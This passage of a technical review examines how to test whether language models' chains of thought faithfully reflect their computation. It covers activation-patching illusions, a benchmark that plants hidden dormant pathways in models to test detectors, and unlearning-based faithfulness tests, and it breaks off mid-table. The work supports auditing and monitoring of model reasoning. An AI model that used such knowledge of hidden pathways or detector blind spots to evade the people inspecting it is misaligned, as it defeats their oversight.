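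In language models, Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions mainly inside the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), where many directions of the hidden activation have no effect on the MLP's output. They argue that an MLP is likely to contain one whenever it lies between two components that pass a feature from one to the other. They tested GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right name, and found a misleading direction in a layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to that task. They consider patches to the full activation between layers less prone to the problem. Most patching tests of chains of thought change that activation, so their risk is lower but still present.

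### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". In their view, a patch that activates a dormant pathway reveals something true about the network's causal structure. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a network can do. But a faithfulness test is meant to identify which computation produced the answer, so a pathway the model never used is misleading there, whether or not we call it an illusion.

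They also object to the check that Makelov and colleagues use to identify illusions. The check splits $v$ into a part that the next weights map to zero and the remainder, then patches along the remainder alone. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is suspect. Wu and colleagues apply this to $h_3$ in the three-unit network, which is clearly the right direction. The remainder is $[0, 0.4, 0.2]$, and patching along it gives an output of only 1.8. This loses 80% of the change from 1 to 5, so the check marks the right direction as suspect.

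This result depends on the length of the vector. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues write that the original code rescales the vector to length 1 and that this makes the loss even larger. In fact, rescaling removes the loss, because the patched activation becomes $[1, 1.6, 1.8]$ and the output is 5. But the misleading direction also passes the check with rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the right direction. Either way, the check can't tell the two directions apart in this network, so the objection to it stands. The network has only one output, though, and the check may do better in an MLP with many.

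The other disagreement is about the evidence from real models. In the experiment with names, patching along directions in the MLP layers produced the expected name at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the problems. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report that patches in their own work often succeed about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had used a more sensitive measure, based on how far the patch shifted the model's preference between the two names. Their evidence therefore shows that a hidden pathway can shift this preference but rarely changes the answer.

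### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Neither side could check which mechanism a patch had used. Liu and Chen made this check possible by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Their benchmark has two tasks, each with two possible next words. In the agreement task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The margin is the difference between the model's scores for the two words, and its sign determines the answer. A patch brings in information from a similar prompt with the other answer, and it succeeds if the model switches to that answer.

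Each planted unit reads the activation $z(x)$ that enters the MLP of a later layer and computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot z(x) - b)$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot z(x)$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. For example, if the largest natural value is 4 and $b$ is 4.2, a patch that raises the value to 5 makes the unit output 0.8, which then shifts the margin.

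Each altered model had 24 planted units. Half read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so a patch could activate them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The others read directions in which natural activations hardly vary.

The benchmark has four kinds of pathway, which differ in what the planted units act on. Silent pathways write straight to the output. Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron, and distributed pathways drive 64. A check on individual units can detect all three, because they push some unit outside its natural range. The fourth kind acts through 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

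To label an intervention, Liu and Chen reran the patched model with the planted pathways switched off. A successful patch that no longer gives the expected answer in this rerun is a wrong-mechanism success. For example, if the margin is 4 with the pathways and -1 without them, the answer changes, so the patch succeeded only because of a pathway. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the answer stays the same, but the pathways supplied more than half of the margin, so Liu and Chen call the intervention pathway-dominated. If the margin falls from 4 to 3, neither label applies.

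The interventions included replacing the whole activation at one position, adding mean-difference vectors of varying strength, and patching along directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS). Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, each a combination of model, task, patch location and other settings. Both counts include unmodified models and some smaller side experiments.

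### Distance from natural activations

If wrong-mechanism successes came from unusual activations, a tester could look for them by measuring how far each patched activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest ones with principal component analysis (local PCA).

They scored these measures with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. A value below 0.5 means the measure tends to score genuine successes higher.

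On the gender task, both distances gave AUROCs below chance for every model and every kind of pathway, ranging from 0.21 to 0.46. An AUROC of 0.21 means that the genuine success was further from the natural activations in about four out of five pairs. On the agreement task, the AUROCs were also below chance for GPT-2 and Qwen, and close to chance for the Pythia models. The highest AUROC in any setting was 0.62.

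Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can activate a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer through the natural mechanism often takes a larger one. This may partly reflect their design, since they set the thresholds just above the natural range and chose how strongly the units affect the margin. Naturally occurring pathways could be harder to activate.

The distances are useful for some purposes. When Liu and Chen included unsuccessful interventions and asked which interventions were pathway-dominated, both distances scored between 0.65 and 0.84 for visible pathways. Large departures tend to activate hidden units. But researchers draw conclusions from successful patches, and among those the distances gave little or misleading information.

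### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen propose looking at the later layers instead. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), estimates how much of the answer depends on activity outside the range of natural runs with the same answer. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final position, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
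2. Run the patched model and note its answer and its margin, $\mathrm{LD}$.
3. Repeat the patched run, but clamp each of these neurons to its range for that answer, working through the layers in order. A value outside the range moves to the nearest end. This run gives a new margin, $\mathrm{LD}_{\Pi}$.
4. Divide the lost margin by the typical margin in natural runs:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\Pi})\bigr)}{\mathrm{median}\,|\mathrm{LD}(x)|}$$

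If the patched margin is 3, the clamped margin is 0.5 and the typical natural margin is 2.5, HPC is $(3 - 0.5)/2.5 = 1$. This means that activity outside the natural ranges adds as much margin as a typical natural run has.

Clamping works well on the small network that Grant and colleagues designed by hand. It removes the class-A decision in the first patched case, where the decision depended on the hidden unit $u_3$, and keeps it in the second, where it did not. Projecting onto the convex hull had removed the decision in both cases.

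The table gives the range of AUROCs among successful interventions, across all four models and both tasks. Mahalanobis distance, another measure of distance from the natural activations, accounts for how much they vary in each direction. Grant and colleagues' method adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to natural ones and measures how much the margin changes.

| Detector | Visible pathways | Pathways within natural ranges |
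|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Method from Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC with clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with local projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

HPC is clearly the best method for visible pathways, but partly by design. A silent planted unit is always zero in natural runs, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation that produces the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible pathways as a sanity check.

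The pathway whose neurons all stay in range is harder to detect. Clamping scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant first moves each layer's activation towards the nearest natural activations for the same answer, so it can also respond to unusual combinations of neuron values. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 on the Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen. On the gender task it remained close to chance, at 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, and no detector was reliable in every setting.

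Individual results also varied between computers. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and random seed on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 total successes to 66 of 853, and one AUROC changed by 0.21. The averages over many configurations are therefore more trustworthy than any single result.

### Searching for a direction that works

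The risk is greater when researchers search for the patch that gives the best result. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes DAS, which uses gradient descent to train a rotation of the activation space so that patches produce the expected answer as often as possible. This objective scores a patch the same whether it works through a natural or a hidden mechanism.

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible planted pathways. In the gender task, 81 to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen. DAS relied less on the planted pathways when the natural signal was strong and easy to find.

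Liu and Chen also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the main directions of natural variation or the direction DAS had learned on the unmodified model. On the gender task in GPT-2, it still succeeded in 12 to 26% of cases with visible pathways, and all of those successes were pathway-dominated. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a learned direction belongs to the natural mechanism.

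This matters for tests of reasoning that select activations by their results. Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the states that had led to correct answers. This is a less flexible search than DAS, but it also favours whatever produces the answer.

### Results in unmodified models

Planted pathways show which detectors work, but not how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. Liu and Chen therefore applied HPC to successful patches in the four unmodified models. For three of the models, they also included the task with names. They counted a patch as suspicious if its HPC was above 1.

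In every model and task, none of the successful patches that replaced the whole activation at one position were suspicious. This result is the most relevant to chains of thought because tests of reasoning tokens mostly copy whole activations. For mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the suspicious share was at most 0.8%.

Restricted DAS gave similar results in most models. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded only the learned direction and one main direction of natural variation. The method still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes was suspicious. They think the natural signal probably extends beyond the few excluded directions.

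Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one main direction excluded, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task were suspicious. Excluding four directions gave similar numbers. All the suspicious successes came from patches at the final token, which pushed neurons outside their usual range. Those neurons are also active in natural runs. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and clamping can overstate the dependence if later layers react to it. The patches also moved the activation 2.5 to 7 times as far from the natural ones as whole-activation patches at the same place did. Measuring distance would therefore have flagged them, although it failed on the planted pathways.

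The zeros for whole-activation patches are good evidence that the patches did not depend on individual neurons at abnormal values, but they provide almost no evidence about abnormal combinations of values, which are the main concern when a patch mixes activations from two runs. Liu and Chen tested the same criterion on known wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It caught 80 to 94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used pathways within natural ranges.

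The benchmark's patches are also less disruptive than most patches of reasoning. Its paired prompts share a template and differ in one variable, so an activation from one should fit fairly well into the other. By contrast, the CoT Mediation Index takes its activations from a prompt without reasoning, and Mehrafarin and colleagues moved states from a written solution into a different prompt.

The benchmark includes only choices between two next words, and nobody has tested whether the results transfer to long reasoning. HPC checks only MLP neurons at the final position. In a chain of thought, a patch at one step can influence hundreds of later tokens through attention before the model reaches its answer, and HPC would miss a hidden pathway at any of those positions. The method also needs natural runs with the same output. "Same output" is easy to define for "he" and "she", but two chains of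 thought that both end in "No" may have little else in common.

### Keeping patched activations natural

Researchers can also try to prevent the problem by constraining the patch itself. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss, a training penalty that compares the patched activation $\hat{h}$ with a target $h_{CL}$. The target is the average of natural activations that have the properties the patch should produce. If a patch should turn a singular subject into a plural one, the target is the average over prompts with plural subjects. The penalty is

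$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\,\lVert h_{CL} \rVert}$$

The first term shrinks as the two vectors get closer, and subtracting the second lowers the penalty when they point in the same direction. Grant and colleagues added this penalty to the training of Boundless DAS on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. With a small weight, the penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones and preserved accuracy.

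Grant and colleagues also tested a modified version on artificial data with ten classes, using it in place of the usual objective. The Earth Mover's Distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with either objective. The learned directions also worked better on a group of classes left out of training, which is useful evidence that the directions captured something more general. However, they did not check whether any patch used a hidden pathway.

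In the small network, the class-A average fell on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a penalty that pulls a patch towards that average could make a correct patch fail. The method also can't help with a patch that copies a whole activation, because such a patch has nothing to train.

Liu and Chen instead tried a penalty on the later layers, where hidden pathways act. It discourages MLP activations that differ from those in natural runs with the expected answer. On the gender task in GPT-2, the penalty reduced the pathway-dominated share of DAS successes from at least 98.5% to less than 5% for visible pathways. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92–100% of the remaining ones were pathway-dominated. The penalty can steer a search towards the natural mechanism if the search has access to that mechanism.

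A more ambitious approach is to learn what natural activations look like. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion activations from Llama models. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by gradually removing the noise. To correct an altered activation, Luo and colleagues mix it with an equal share of noise and have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The corrected activation should keep the intended content and look more natural.

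They tested this on steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change what a model writes about or how it behaves. Strong steering often makes the text repetitive or incoherent. After the correction, the text was more fluent while expressing the intended concept just as strongly. This suggests that unnatural activations caused part of the damage, but a hidden pathway can also produce fluent text.

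The method has two limitations as a check on patching. First, the diffusion model treats each token's activation separately, without its context. The Earth activation is natural by itself, so the model would not detect that it is out of place in the Moon question. Second, the correction also alters natural activations. When Luo and colleagues passed unaltered activations through it, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. A tester who corrects a patch would therefore need to apply the same correction without the patch, to measure how much the correction changes the answer.

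*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* also models natural activations, by fitting curved surfaces to them. Distances along these surfaces closely matched the differences between the model's natural outputs, with a correlation of 0.999 for questions about ages, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. The method needs answers with a known order or structure, which the steps of a chain of thought usually lack.

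### Distance thresholds

Some researchers use a simple cutoff instead. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a software library for reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. The library measures the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation $a$ from natural ones with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a - \mu)}$$

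It flags the patch if $D > 2$. A flagged patch counts as harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in reward between the two answers, and as pernicious otherwise.

The cutoff of 2 makes sense for a single number, because about 95% of values in a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the mean. But the average of $D^2$ over natural activations equals the number of dimensions. One of the models Nadaf studied has 4,096-dimensional activations, so a typical natural activation has a $D$ of about 64. Unless the software rescales the distance, it will flag practically every activation, patched or not.

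The classification then depends only on the rule for effects, which labels almost any component with a large effect as pernicious. But a component that the model relies on should have a large effect when patched. A small effect doesn't prove that a patch is harmless either, because an unnatural activation can hide a real dependence. Nadaf calls the method a partial mitigation and reports no test of the threshold.

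Calibrating the cutoff better wouldn't fix the problem that the benchmark revealed. If a tester discarded every successful patch beyond a certain distance, then on the gender task, averaged over possible cutoffs, this would remove a larger share of the genuine successes than of the wrong-mechanism ones. The tester can't simply reverse the rule, because in the Pythia models distance separated the two kinds of success only about as well as chance on the agreement task, and in unmodified Qwen the suspicious patches were the distant ones.

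A cutoff on the patched activation's distance from natural activations is even less informative for tests that copy whole reasoning states. If the reference set includes the source run, the distance to the nearest natural activation is exactly zero, however badly the copied state fits the run that receives it.

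## Unlearning a reasoning step and watching the answer

Unlearning avoids the mixture of activations from two runs that patching creates. Tutek and colleagues use it in FUR, their test of parametric faithfulness.

### From a written step to a new answer

For the Moon question, the test has five stages:

1. The model reads the question and the answer options, with an instruction to think step by step, and writes a chain of thought. It always picks the most probable next token, so each question gives one chain.
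2. A program splits the chain into sentences. Each sentence counts as a step.
3. The researcher trains a copy of the model to make one step less likely, for example "Sound needs air or other matter to travel through".
4. The altered copy reads the question again and has to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. The prompt ends with an open bracket, so the next token is the letter of an option.
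5. The researcher compares this answer with the original model's direct answer. If "No" has become "Yes", the step counts as faithful.

The researcher repeats the last three stages for every other step, each time starting from the original model.

During training, the step appears after the question and the earlier reasoning, but the prompt in stage 4 contains no reasoning. If the direct answer changes, the training must have altered something the model also uses outside the passage it was trained on.

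### The training objective

Ordinary training raises the probability of a text. The simplest kind of unlearning, gradient ascent, reverses this and lowers the probability. Nothing limits how far it goes, so it often wrecks the model. FUR uses negative preference optimization (NPO), which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

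Here $y$ is a word from the target step and $x$ is the text before it. The trained model assigns the word probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the frozen copy assigns it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The average runs over the forget set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}$, which contains the words to unlearn, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

Write $r$ for the ratio of the two probabilities. It starts at 1 and falls as the word becomes less likely. Differentiating the loss gives the strength of the downward push, relative to gradient ascent:

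$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

This is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as $r$ does, so the push eventually fades. With $\beta = 0.1$ it fades slowly. The strength is still 0.92 when the word has a fifth of its original probability, and 0.67 when it has a thousandth. Over a few updates, NPO therefore behaves much like gradient ascent, and limiting collateral damage depends mostly on other precautions.

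One of them is a second term in the loss, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on unrelated text:

$$\mathcal{K}_{\mathrm{RT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RT}}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} + \mathcal{K}_{\mathrm{RT}}$$

Tutek and colleagues build the retain set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RT}}$ from words in four reasoning steps that they draw at random from other questions in the same dataset.

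This term can only pull the model back after it has moved. Before the first update the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and does not affect the direction of that update. In an example from Tutek and colleagues, the original answer lost all its probability after a single update, so the retain set cannot have limited the damage.

### Precautions against wider damage

The other precautions restrict what the training can change. Each multilayer perceptron has two weight matrices, and FUR updates only the second, which earlier research had identified as a place where models store facts. Everything else, including attention, stays fixed.

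FUR also unlearns only content words (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers). In the step about sound, it makes "sound" and "air" less likely but does not target "or" and "to". Before adding this restriction, Tutek and colleagues often saw models lose the ability to write out reasoning. FUR also skips steps with fewer than two content tokens, such as a stray "1." from a numbered list.

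Finally, training stops after five updates for each step. Tutek and colleagues also considered ROME and MEMIT, two methods that edit individual facts directly. Both require facts in a fixed format, which free-form reasoning rarely has, and both work poorly with paraphrases.

### Efficacy, specificity and general ability

Three controls check whether the unlearning removed the step and left the rest of the model intact. The first is efficacy, the relative fall in the probability of the target step. For a step $r_i$ of $T$ tokens that follows the text $\mathrm{pf}_i$ (the question and the earlier steps), Tutek and colleagues define

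$$p_{\mathcal{M}}(r_i) = \frac{1}{T}\prod_{j} p_{\mathcal{M}}(r_{i,j} \mid \mathrm{pf}_i, r_{i,<j}), \qquad E^{(i)} = 1 - \frac{p_{\mathcal{M}^{(i)*}}(r_i)}{p_{\mathcal{M}}(r_i)}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the original model and $\mathcal{M}^{(i)*}$ is the model after it has unlearned step $i$ alone.

They call $p_{\mathcal{M}}(r_i)$ a length-normalised probability, but their formula divides the product by $T$. Length normalisation usually takes the $T$-th root instead, which gives a typical probability per token. The division does not affect efficacy, because the factor $1/T$ cancels. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) reruns FUR mostly with the original code and prints the same formula.

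The difference affects how much unlearning a given efficacy implies. If a 20-token step has an efficacy of 43%, the printed formula implies that each token has lost about 3% of its probability on average. With the root, the average loss is about 43% per token, which would be much more thorough unlearning.

Efficacy should not reach 100% in either case. At 100%, the step would have a probability of zero, and a model that can no longer produce an ordinary sentence has probably lost its fluency too. Unlearning should make the step a less likely line of reasoning but keep it possible.

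The second control, specificity, is the share of answers that stay the same on a held-out set of 20 other questions from the same dataset:

$$S = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \mathbb{1}[y_k^* = y_k]$$

Here $y_k$ and $y_k^*$ are the answers to question $k$ before and after unlearning, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A specificity of 95% means one answer in 20 changed. Tutek and colleagues note that this measure can be too strict, since some held-out questions may need the fact the model unlearned.

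The third control is accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Running the full test after unlearning every step would have taken too much computation, so they ran it only for the steps in ten chains per model and dataset.

Tutek and colleagues applied FUR to four small open models trained to follow instructions. Besides StrategyQA, they used ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, which contain school science questions, and Sports, in which the model judges whether statements about sport are plausible. They took up to 250 questions from each dataset. In the conference version, they also report results on a fifth dataset, TruthfulQA. The table gives efficacy and specificity in per cent for the first four.

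| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA | MMLU before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 43.2 / 98.3 | 44.1 / 97.7 | 20.8 / 98.1 | 48.3 / 95.7 | 63.9 / 63.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 30.7 / 98.1 | 36.6 / 96.1 | 29.3 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 96.9 | 60.4 / 60.2–60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.5 / 96.4 | 72.1 / 97.6 | 50.6 / 94.8 | 65.4 / 96.3 | 59.0 / 58.8–59.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 40.8 / 99.5 | 44.2 / 99.4 | 31.1 / 97.0 | 18.7 / 98.2 | 69.9 / 69.6–69.9 |

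Specificity is high partly because of how Tutek and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. For every model and dataset, they tried several rates on 30 questions and kept the one with the highest efficacy whose specificity still rounded to at least 95%. With LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, tripling the rate raised efficacy from 35.2% to 66.0% but lowered specificity from 97.6% to 91.2%, so they rejected the higher rate. The table shows that the chosen rates also worked on the larger sets of questions. They did not choose rates by how often answers changed, which would have biased the main result.

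MMLU was not used in the selection, so its stable scores are more independent evidence that the models kept their general knowledge. They provide little evidence about damage close to the target, such as the loss of other facts about sound.

### Two faithfulness scores

The hard score classifies a whole chain. It is 1 if unlearning any one of the steps changes the direct answer from $y$ to something else:

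$$\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{hard}} = \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, r_i \text{ such that } y \neq y^{(i)*}\bigr]$$

The soft score belongs to a single step and measures how much probability the original answer loses:

$$\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid \mathcal{M}) - p(y \mid \mathcal{M}^{(i)*})$$

If the probability of "No" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after the model unlearns the step about sound, the soft score of that step is 0.3. The answer is still "No", so this step alone would not make the chain faithful by the hard score. Tutek and colleagues give the range of the soft score as 0 to 1. But the score is negative when unlearning makes the original answer more likely, as it does for one step in their illustration.

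The hard score is lenient, because a chain counts as faithful even if only one of its eight steps matters. Mitsuhashi and colleagues explain that a changed answer after any of the five updates for a step is enough, so a chain of seven steps has 35 chances to pass.

### How often the answers changed

Tutek and colleagues compared FUR with the added-mistakes test, using GPT-4o mini to write the mistakes. They calculated the percentage of chains that count as faithful under each test, using only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Each cell shows the percentage for FUR, followed by the percentage for added mistakes.

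| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

The average is 48% for FUR and 37% for added mistakes, and FUR is higher in 12 of the 16 cases. Mitsuhashi and colleagues reproduced the FUR rates. Averaged over the four datasets, they found 36.3% for LLaMA-3-8B and 67.6% for the 3B model, compared with 36.0% and 67.2% in the original experiment.

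Tutek and colleagues suggest that contextual tests may underestimate faithfulness. The comparison only weakly supports this, because their version of the added-mistakes test is less likely to change a model's answer than Lanham and colleagues' original. The model answers from the original chain with one sentence altered, rather than continuing the reasoning from the mistake. For a question about whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the altered sentence describes him as a talented mathematician. But the chain still supports "No", because a later sentence explains that clever rhymes about numbers are not the same as solving complex problems.

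Unlearning an individual step changed the answer in 8 to 32% of cases, a lower rate than for whole chains. For the 3B model on StrategyQA, 27% of steps changed the answer when unlearned, and chains had about 8.5 steps. If these changes were independent across steps, roughly nine chains in ten would contain at least one. The actual share was 71%, so the changes cluster in certain questions. Some chains may contain several steps that matter, or the model's confidence in some answers may be so low that almost any update changes them.

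### Changes in the later reasoning

A changed answer might reflect only a shallow shift towards another answer letter. To test this, Tutek and colleagues had the altered models write new chains of thought and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the old and new chains supported different options. They did in 67 to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues conclude that unlearning had a deep effect and that the unlearned step had been faithful reasoning.

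These figures are less impressive because they include only cases where the altered model had changed its answer and gave the same new answer with and without a chain of thought. A chain that leads to a new answer would normally argue for it, whatever caused the change. The result does rule out the possibility that the altered models usually keep their old reasoning and attach a different letter to it. But a model that had lost some other piece of knowledge could also write a coherent argument for a wrong option, so the new chains are not evidence that losing the target step caused the change.

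### Comparison with human ratings

The soft score agreed only weakly with human judgments of which steps matter. Fifteen volunteers, all master's or doctoral students familiar with language technology, rated how strongly each of 100 steps from the two LLaMA models supported the model's answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each step received one rating. The correlation between these ratings and the soft score was 0.15, and it rose to 0.27 after Tutek and colleagues removed the steps whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely.

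They interpret this as further evidence that faithfulness and plausibility are different things. That is fairly likely, since a model may depend on a fact that a reader considers a minor detail. However, a noisy or inaccurate soft score would also correlate weakly with human ratings, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The sample makes the correlation harder to interpret. Of the 100 steps, 60 had soft scores above 0.5, 20 had scores between 0.25 and 0.5, and 20 had scores of -0.25 or lower. Steps with little effect were missing, so the study could not show whether people rate them lower than the influential ones. A weak correlation also doesn't mean that readers found the influential steps implausible, although Tutek and colleagues sometimes describe the result that way.

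### What a changed answer is evidence of

FUR takes every answer without a chain of thought, so it tests whether the model's direct answers depend on the knowledge in a step. It cannot show whether a model uses its written steps to reach an answer, because the altered model is never given the reasoning whose faithfulness is in question.

This is why the direct answer has to match the answer after reasoning. If the model answers the Moon question "No" directly but "Yes" after reasoning, the reasoning can hardly explain the direct answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which also uses FUR, applies the same restriction. The restriction excludes questions where reasoning changed the answer, although those are the clearest cases of a chain of thought affecting the answer.

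On the remaining questions, the model gives the same answer without the chain, so a text-edit test that removes the whole chain would show the reasoning to be unnecessary. Tutek and colleagues reply that unnecessary reasoning can still be accurate. If the fact that sound needs air led the model directly to "No", a later chain that states this fact describes the computation correctly, even though the model did not need to write it down.

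A model can give the same answer with and without a chain of thought but reach it in different ways. Tutek and colleagues argue that questions with matching answers are the only ones where one can be confident that the model reasons the same way in both cases. On yes-or-no questions, however, two unrelated processes would often agree by chance. LLaMA-3-8B answers 68% of the StrategyQA questions correctly without a chain of thought and 74% with one. Two independent processes with these accuracies would agree on about 59% of the questions.

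The result of unlearning is also harder to interpret when the step states the answer. In an example from Mitsuhashi and colleagues, the model has to choose an object that refracts light. Its last step names eyeglasses as a great example, and unlearning that step changes the answer. But the training made "eyeglasses" less likely in response to this question, so the answer could have changed because it was suppressed directly, without the model losing any knowledge about refraction. The published procedure does not exclude such steps, and a single one can make a whole chain count as faithful.

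FUR is best suited to steps that express general facts, such as sound needing a medium. When a step is a conclusion about the particular question, such as the sound not reaching the astronaut, it is less clear which stored knowledge the training should remove. Tutek and colleagues chose language tasks partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic, so the results may not carry over to mathematical reasoning.

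### Why the score is called a lower bound

An unchanged answer has at least three possible explanations. The unlearning may not have removed the knowledge the model used, the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or the chain may be unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues do not treat an unchanged answer as evidence of unfaithfulness because FUR cannot distinguish between these explanations.

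They are much more confident about changed answers. If every changed answer reveals a faithful chain, and some faithful chains produce no change, the true share of faithful chains is at least as high as the score. They therefore call the score a lower bound, provided that a valid intervention caused the change.

Suppose answers change for 40 chains out of 100. If the loss of the target knowledge caused all 40 changes, at least 40 chains are faithful. If 15 of the changes had some other cause, the test shows only that at least 25 chains are faithful, so the 40% score is not a lower bound.

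Efficacy, specificity and MMLU scores are meant to show that the condition holds, but they are averages over many steps and questions, and the condition must hold for each changed answer. A model can keep 19 of 20 held-out answers and still change the answer under test because unlearning damaged something other than the target step. Mitsuhashi and colleagues object on these grounds that a changed answer need not result only from losing the step's knowledge.

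## Whether collateral damage can produce the same result

Unlearning the step about sound changes the answer to the Moon question from "No" to "Yes", but this may be because the training disturbed how the model handles the question. In that case, the answer would have changed even if the model had never used the fact.

The update might weaken other knowledge, such as that the Moon has no air, alter how the model processes the word "hear", or make "Yes" more likely for every question. The disturbance might also be very small. If the model originally gave "No" a probability of 51%, almost any change to the weights could switch its answer to "Yes".

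Tutek and colleagues write that FUR identifies faithful explanations with high precision, which means few of its positive results are false. They could not measure the precision because nobody knows which chains are faithful, but their results on held-out questions allow a rough estimate.

### An estimate from the held-out questions

If the specificity is $S$, an answer that has nothing to do with the unlearned step changes with probability $1 - S$. A chain of $T$ steps passes the hard test if any one of them changes the answer. If chance changes were independent from step to step, the share of chains that pass by chance alone would be

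$$1 - S^{T}$$

For LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA, $S$ is 0.957 and a chain has 3.9 steps on average, so chance alone would give a score of about 16%. The reported score is 31%, so chance could account for about half of it. For Phi-3-mini on ARC-Challenge, $S$ is 0.995 and a chain has 7.75 steps on average, so chance would give about 4%. The reported score is 39%.

As an illustration, the table repeats this calculation for every model and dataset using the published averages. Each cell shows the percentage of chains expected to pass by chance, then the percentage reported as faithful under FUR.

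| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
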